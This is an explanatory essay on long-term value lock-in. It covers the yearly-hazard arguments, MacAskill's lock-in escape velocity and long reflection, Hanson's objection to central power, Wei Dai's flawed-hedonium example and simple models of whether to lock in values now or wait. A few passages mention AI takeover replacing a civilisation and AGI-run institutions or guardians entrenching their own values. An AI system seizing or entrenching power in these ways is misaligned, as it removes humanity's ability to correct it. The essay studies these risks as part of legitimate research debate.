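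Finnveden and colleagues also give an argument that applies whichever route the world takes. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it should eventually enter one. They call this a "solid reason" to expect some features of society to stabilise. Karnofsky had similarly argued that a society that rejects lock-in keeps getting chances to change its mind, but may never get out if it accepts lock-in for even a few years.

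Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of lock-in is 0.1% a year. The chance of avoiding it for 5,000 years is then 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%, so the chance that lock-in happens in that time is about 99%.

This result holds only if the yearly chance of lock-in does not fade away. If it started at 0.1% but fell steadily, halving every century, the chance that lock-in would ever happen would be only about 13%. Finnveden and colleagues answer that if several stable states seem possible now and later become permanently very unlikely, some minimal stabilisation has already taken place. That follows from their definition, but it makes the conclusion much weaker, because a world that had permanently ruled out tyranny while leaving everything else open would count as minimally stabilised.

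Leaving a stable state must also be much rarer than entering one. If the world has a 0.1% chance of entering one each year and a 1% chance of leaving, it will be locked in only about 9% of the time. Each spell would last a century on average, far short of the report's standard of millions of years. If the yearly chance of leaving were one in a million, the world would be locked in 99.9% of the time. The yearly-chance argument therefore depends on the rest of the report to show that states with such a tiny chance of exit are possible.

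The argument also doesn't show when lock-in will happen or whose values will win. If the chance of lock-in is 0.1% a year, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen in the next century. If one kind of order has a yearly chance of 0.09% and another has 0.01%, the first is nine times as likely to be the one locked in, whatever its merits.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A new order's chance of exit might not need to be that tiny at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make another twenty very likely, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues had already argued that an institution could become stable gradually, which would let it spread the costs, wait for better technology and postpone deciding exactly what to lock in.

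Whether the process works depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the leaders have a 10% risk of losing power in the first stage. If the risk halves at each later stage, they have about an 81% chance of holding power forever. If it stays at 10% per stage, they have only a 12% chance of getting through 20 stages, and they will eventually lose power. But if the first stage lasts ten years and each later stage is twice as long as the one before, 20 stages add up to about ten million years. So even leaders who never reach escape velocity might last long enough to meet the report's standard.

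MacAskill describes several ways to lower the risk from one stage to the next. Besides the AGI-run institutions and immortality that the report discusses, he considers the ability to design new beings. A dictator wouldn't need to watch citizens who had been designed to support the regime. People might also rewrite their own minds, for example by making themselves unshakeably loyal to a party, and social pressure could make this common even without a dictator.

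He expects people in power to want such measures. They would have good reasons to start with temporary measures, such as surveillance to stop terrorists from making biological weapons. Longer lives would also give them more to gain from staying in power. He also points to past purges, from the thirteenth-century crusade against the Cathars to the Khmer Rouge. These examples are good evidence that rulers try to entrench their values, but much weaker evidence that they succeed. The Khmer Rouge, for example, lost Cambodia's capital within four years.

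The world government example also begins after the hardest step, since its leaders have no outside rivals. MacAskill's other example starts earlier, while rivals still exist. He suggests that the American founders may already have locked in some of their values, because the constitution helped liberal ideas survive and gain power for more than 250 years. But for that lock-in to succeed, the United States would still have to win the race to superintelligence and build those ideas into the order that followed. Rivals could interrupt the process at any stage before that.

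In the essay, MacAskill mainly argues against the view that, apart from preventing extinction, nothing we do now will predictably affect the distant future. He replies that even extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling the region. He also points out that an AI takeover would probably replace one civilisation with another. Anyone who thinks preventing a takeover matters for the long run therefore accepts that events this century can affect what kind of civilisation lasts. It would be odd to rule out in advance that whether the US or China becomes dominant could affect this too.

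This is a good reply to people who treat AI takeover as a special case, but it doesn't show how much of the future will be settled soon. A simpler argument on the EA Forum is that values will change more slowly once technology, the economy and population also change more slowly, which resembles the report's point about technological maturity. That supports a slowdown, though not necessarily one that begins this century or lasts for millions of years.

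MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, leaving about two thirds unresolved in 2100. Variance measures how far possible outcomes spread around their average, and a fall of a third would narrow the typical spread (the standard deviation) by about 18%. He attributes most of the fall in variance to things other than human extinction or AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement rather than the result of a calculation.

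## Could locking in any values be good when we may be morally mistaken?

Finnveden and colleagues spend only three short paragraphs on whether stable institutions would be desirable, and their answer depends on what the institution fixes. It might fix a full set of values, such as one religion's teaching on every question. It might fix a few protections, such as basic human rights, and leave people free to disagree about the rest. Or it might fix a procedure, such as democratic voting, while the resulting decisions keep changing.

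The Forethought text of "AGI and Lock-in" warns that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. But it says that enshrining some basic rights for a very long time might be good. It also calls it "plausibly good" for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from taking over later. For example, a democracy that protects nothing permanently can elect a party that abolishes elections.

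Finnveden and colleagues accept that protecting a procedure might require some of the methods a tyrant would use to protect a doctrine, and that whoever builds the protection would have to leave out any parts that prevent progress. They don't explain how the builders would recognise those parts. Even a modest protection includes moral judgements that could be wrong. For example, a permanent ban on torture requires a view about which beings can suffer.

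### A flawed argument for a better design

Wei Dai described how lock-in could fail even if the stored values never change, in a comment on the Forethought report's forum post the day the report appeared. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most pleasure, net of pain. It makes hedonium, a hypothetical material designed to produce as much pleasure as possible from a given amount of resources. One of its AI systems then finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design would be twice as efficient. The argument depends on a flaw in the system's reasoning, but nobody notices because the flaw is widespread in the civilisation. The civilisation adopts the new design, which is really optimised for something else, and loses what it had meant to preserve.

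It could try to prevent this by locking in one specific design of hedonium instead of pleasure in general. Wei Dai replied that the original design might already be flawed or far from the best. A bad argument could also mislead the civilisation about how to get more of that design. For example, an AI system might wrongly conclude that it should engage in acausal trade, which means doing favours for distant agents it can never contact, in the expectation that similar agents will do the same. Wei Dai hoped that people would one day understand correct reasoning well enough to build AI systems without such flaws, but he didn't know how to argue that this was feasible.

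Finnveden broadly agreed. He thought all reasonable civilisations should want to keep thinking about such questions, but that it was unclear how reliably they would reach correct answers. They could improve their chances by repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AI systems review each argument. His best guess was that competent civilisations would probably succeed where a question has a well-defined answer, because it is hard to stay wrong forever with unlimited time and many open-minded people. He was more pessimistic about civilisations strongly attached to their current views. Repeated review, like majority voting among copies, might miss a flaw that all the reviewers share.

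The other option is to block dangerous arguments. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter that reliably recognised them. Finnveden answered that a civilisation could block them by being "unreasonably conservative". It would give most AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on technology and allow none to do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea.

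When Riedel replied that the report argued mostly for feasibility, Wei Dai raised his point about a lock-in that forfeits 99% of the universe's potential value. He also asked whether a civilisation could stop philosophy without stopping technology, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. Neither author answered this in the thread, although Finnveden's filter depends on separating the two. A civilisation that had to stop both might well lose value on the scale Wei Dai had in mind.

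The example shows that someone who is completely certain of a moral theory needs successors who reason well about it, as well as a secure way to store it, to get what they want. It doesn't refute the claim that lock-in is feasible, because a society willing to stagnate could still achieve it.

### Lock in now, or wait?

People who doubt their own values have a reason to wait before locking them in, but waiting gives somebody else time to lock in worse ones. A simple model shows how the two risks compare, though it is only an illustration and neither Finnveden nor his critics have proposed it. Let *p* be the chance that present values are right, *r* the chance that people who wait will find the right values if nobody stops them, and *q* the chance that somebody locks in bad values in the meantime.

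If all wrong outcomes are equally bad, locking in now is better than waiting only if its chance of ending well, *p*, is greater than the chance that waiting ends well, (1 − *q*)*r*. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.6. If *q* is 0.3, waiting has a 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 chance of ending well, so waiting is better. If *q* is 0.8, that chance falls to 0.12, and locking in now is better even though present values are probably wrong. The two options are equal when *q* is two thirds.

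The result changes if some mistakes are much milder than others. Suppose that wrong but decent values would achieve half of what the right ones would, and that only values imposed by somebody else would achieve nothing. With *q* at 0.3, locking in now is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. Waiting is worth 0.7 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.56, so locking in now is slightly better. But half may be far too high. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) starts from the premise that a mostly great future is a narrow target, in which case even slightly wrong values could achieve much less than half of what the right ones would.

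The model also does not define "right". Some people think moral truth is independent of what anybody believes, while others think the right values for a person are the ones that person would accept after enough thought. Someone in the latter group who holds unusual values might expect humanity's shared reflection to reach values they would reject, and so give *r* a low value. A dictator who felt no doubt would set *p* close to 1 and lock in their values immediately, so the formula does not protect against overconfidence.

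The most important omission is that people can change *q*. If a few permanent protections against seizures of power lowered *q* from 0.8 to 0.5, waiting would succeed 30% of the time and would be better than locking in values now. This is the best argument for making a few things permanent early, and it doesn't require anyone to know which values are right.

### The lock-in paradox and the long reflection

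MacAskill had made a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future*, published about two months before the report. He describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values. He argues that if nobody set any rules, cultural evolution would decide the outcome, and the ideologies that built the strongest armies and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress the rest. If lock-in will happen anyway, he writes, we should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). A reviewer of the book in the magazine Prospect agreed that it was better to protect "meta-values", broad principles that make further moral progress possible, than to commit entirely to one political, sexual or religious morality.

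The ideal version is the long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good society would be before it does anything irreversible. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes it as the second of three stages, after humanity has reduced the risk of existential catastrophe and can keep it low, and before it sets out to achieve its potential. Ord suggested that the reflection might take centuries, while MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. MacAskill would protect certain forms of free speech and encourage political experiments. He also raises the possibility of international rules to keep any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law keeps one company from dominating a market.

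More time to reflect might not improve anyone's values. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a long reflection would be dangerous if past moral progress was mostly luck, since another thousand years of change might undo that progress. MacAskill replied that moral change isn't generally a random walk, because good arguments have some influence on what people believe, but he admitted that this influence is weak. The long reflection is meant to give good arguments more opportunity to change people's minds.

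*The Long (Self-)Correction* makes the related argument that humans have to repair their own thinking before they build very powerful technology. It says they have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. If that is correct, extra time will not raise *r* much unless people use it to become better thinkers.

### Hanson's objection to central power

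Hanson attacked the long reflection in October 2021, a year before the report, in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* on Overcoming Bias. He points out that irreversible change is common. Within a few decades, many small choices in the same direction add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. For instance, nobody decided all at once to build cities around cars. An authority that prevented all such changes for centuries would have to control far more of life than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks it would deserve to be called a world government.

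Hanson also doubts that the period would end. People would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, and the period might continue forever. Hanson quotes another critic, Felix Stocker, who asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

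In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson applies this objection to the lock-in paradox. He argues that any power strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to limit competition between countries, could itself take over and stop values from changing. He guesses that central regulation would make values converge much faster than competition would. He complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk.

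Two of Hanson's other posts, both on Overcoming Bias, describe the danger in more detail, though neither addresses the report. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he notes that as the threat of outside competition weakens, governments become freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves. A global government would also be a single point of failure. His suspicion that such governments decay seems to conflict with the fear that they would last forever. He largely resolves this conflict in *Beware Competent World Govt*, where he worries most about a world government that is competent but has bad goals.

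Hanson doubts that existing forms of government could run the world for long. Futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and betting markets choose policies, might do much better. But he worries that a futarchy told to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents happy could be very good at preventing rivals from rising. The AGI-run institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would be similarly good at this.

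In the model, whether waiting is better than locking in present values depends on how likely the guardian is to entrench its own bad values. If a guardian cuts the risk of a hostile takeover from 80% to 10% but has a 70% chance of entrenching bad values, waiting succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 16%. Locking in present values succeeds 20% of the time. If the chance of entrenchment is only 20%, waiting succeeds about 43% of the time. Hanson doesn't estimate the chance of entrenchment, and MacAskill doesn't show that it is small.

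Ord's version is less vulnerable because he wanted only the minimum binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He also warned that a world state with a single point of control could itself lock in bad values. Some EA Forum readers replied to Hanson similarly that a long reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse, as long as society kept seeking the truth. A reflection with fewer restrictions needs a less powerful institution to enforce them, but leaves more room for the competition MacAskill wanted to restrain.

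The order of the stages is also a problem. Critics whose argument appears in the EA Forum's *Long reflection* point out that making humanity safe requires some of the irreversible decisions that were supposed to wait for the reflection. For example, building a world body to control dangerous weapons already settles a lot about who will hold power during the reflection.

The gradual route to stability that Finnveden and colleagues describe has a similar weakness. It might resemble a long reflection if all of humanity took part in settling its values along the way. They note that a small group could also control this process, and nothing in it would force that group to include anyone else.

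### Small and temporary commitments

Some LessWrong writers look for "positive lock-ins", permanent features that would make harmful lock-in less likely. Their examples include preventing human extinction, never banning criticism, and preserving competition so that nobody gains a monopoly over culture. The rule about criticism is the most attractive because it would help people notice if any other rule was a mistake. It would also forbid the ban on philosophy that Finnveden described, but people in power could still ignore criticism. Preserving competition forever is harder to defend because it needs an enforcer strong enough to break up any would-be monopoly, and Hanson's objection applies to that enforcer.

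Others on LessWrong worry more about the opposite danger, that human values will change too much. A superintelligent AI that served human values could also change them through persuasion, drugs, genetic engineering or devices connected to the brain. One writer compares this to a self-driving car that follows a weather vane mounted on its own front. People might approve of every small change and still end up with values that nobody at the start would have accepted. The writer's personal guess is that the chance of this outcome is roughly 50%. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what people wanted.

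One reader concluded that an aligned superintelligence should lock in our values immediately. The reader distinguished what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else, and argued that new facts should change only the latter, so we would lose nothing by fixing our ultimate values. The writer replied that most people can't tell which of their values are which. For example, someone might lock in respect for a social hierarchy as an ultimate value when they had valued it only because they thought it kept the peace. People would therefore need to reflect a good deal before anyone could carry out the proposal safely.

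MacAskill suggested in August 2025, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, that people make commitments explicitly temporary. Major new laws and institutions would expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renewed them. If AI made society change very fast, they could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson had similarly argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

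MacAskill's best example of temporary agreements comes from Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. MacAskill thinks expiry dates make particular sense for questions nobody yet knows the right answer to, such as which rights to give AI systems or how to use resources in space.

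Expiry dates are less suitable for the protections that keep *q* low. If a ban on some catastrophic weapon came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 5% chance of failing each time, it would have only about an 8% chance of surviving 50 renewals, or a thousand years. Expiry dates also need somebody to enforce them. Intelsat's members were sovereign countries that could refuse to sign the next agreement, but citizens of a state that controlled every army could not refuse in the same way.

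MacAskill has since placed the long reflection within a broader idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses "viatopia" for any state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. He thinks a society can pursue wealth, knowledge and low levels of risk before it agrees on what future it wants, just as a teenager with no career in mind can see that a good education keeps options open. He also lists enough stability to stop anyone from easily overturning these arrangements. Viatopia therefore faces the same lock-in paradox as the long reflection, although it doesn't require society to stop changing.

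### If careful reflection leads to one view

The case for waiting would be stronger if careful thinkers tended to reach the same conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues grant that all "philosophically ambitious" institutions might end up behaving very similarly, whatever values they started with. This could happen if there are moral facts that anyone can discover by thinking hard enough, or through Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds, the idea that agents in a very large universe should act on a compromise between their own values and those of distant agents who reason in similar ways. The claim that AGI could stabilise many different sets of values would then hold only for institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions, which Finnveden and colleagues hope would be rare.

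If the shared view were also correct, *r* would be close to 1. With *p* at 0.2, the value of *q* below which waiting is better would rise from two thirds to 0.8. That is a fairly small change, so even perfect convergence wouldn't justify waiting if somebody was very likely to seize control in the meantime. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness. In Wei Dai's example, nearly everybody could converge on the new hedonium because they shared the same flaw.

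Convergence would do more to weaken Hanson's objection. A guardian that kept reflecting honestly would end up with the same values as everybody else, so it would matter less who the guardian was. The danger would be a guardian that stopped reflecting, which MacAskill thinks is a real risk when power is concentrated. He told Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, that people with total power are less likely to improve their values, because such improvement tends to come from dealing with others. He would rather lock in a process of deliberation that leaves room for experiments, which he compares to the US Constitutional Convention.

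Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that enough convergence will happen, because they think most people are unlikely to both find out what is good and want to pursue it. Much of today's moral agreement exists because things like peace and wealth are useful to people with very different goals. Past moral progress may have depended on luck, or may not carry over to new problems. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought's summary of the essay, MacAskill therefore also asks how close groups with very different moral views could get to the best future through compromise and trade.

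If he and Moorhouse are right, the purpose of a fixed procedure would be to settle disputes between people who will never agree, rather than to find the right values. It would have to last as long as those disputes, whereas a procedure for finding the right values could end once people had found them.
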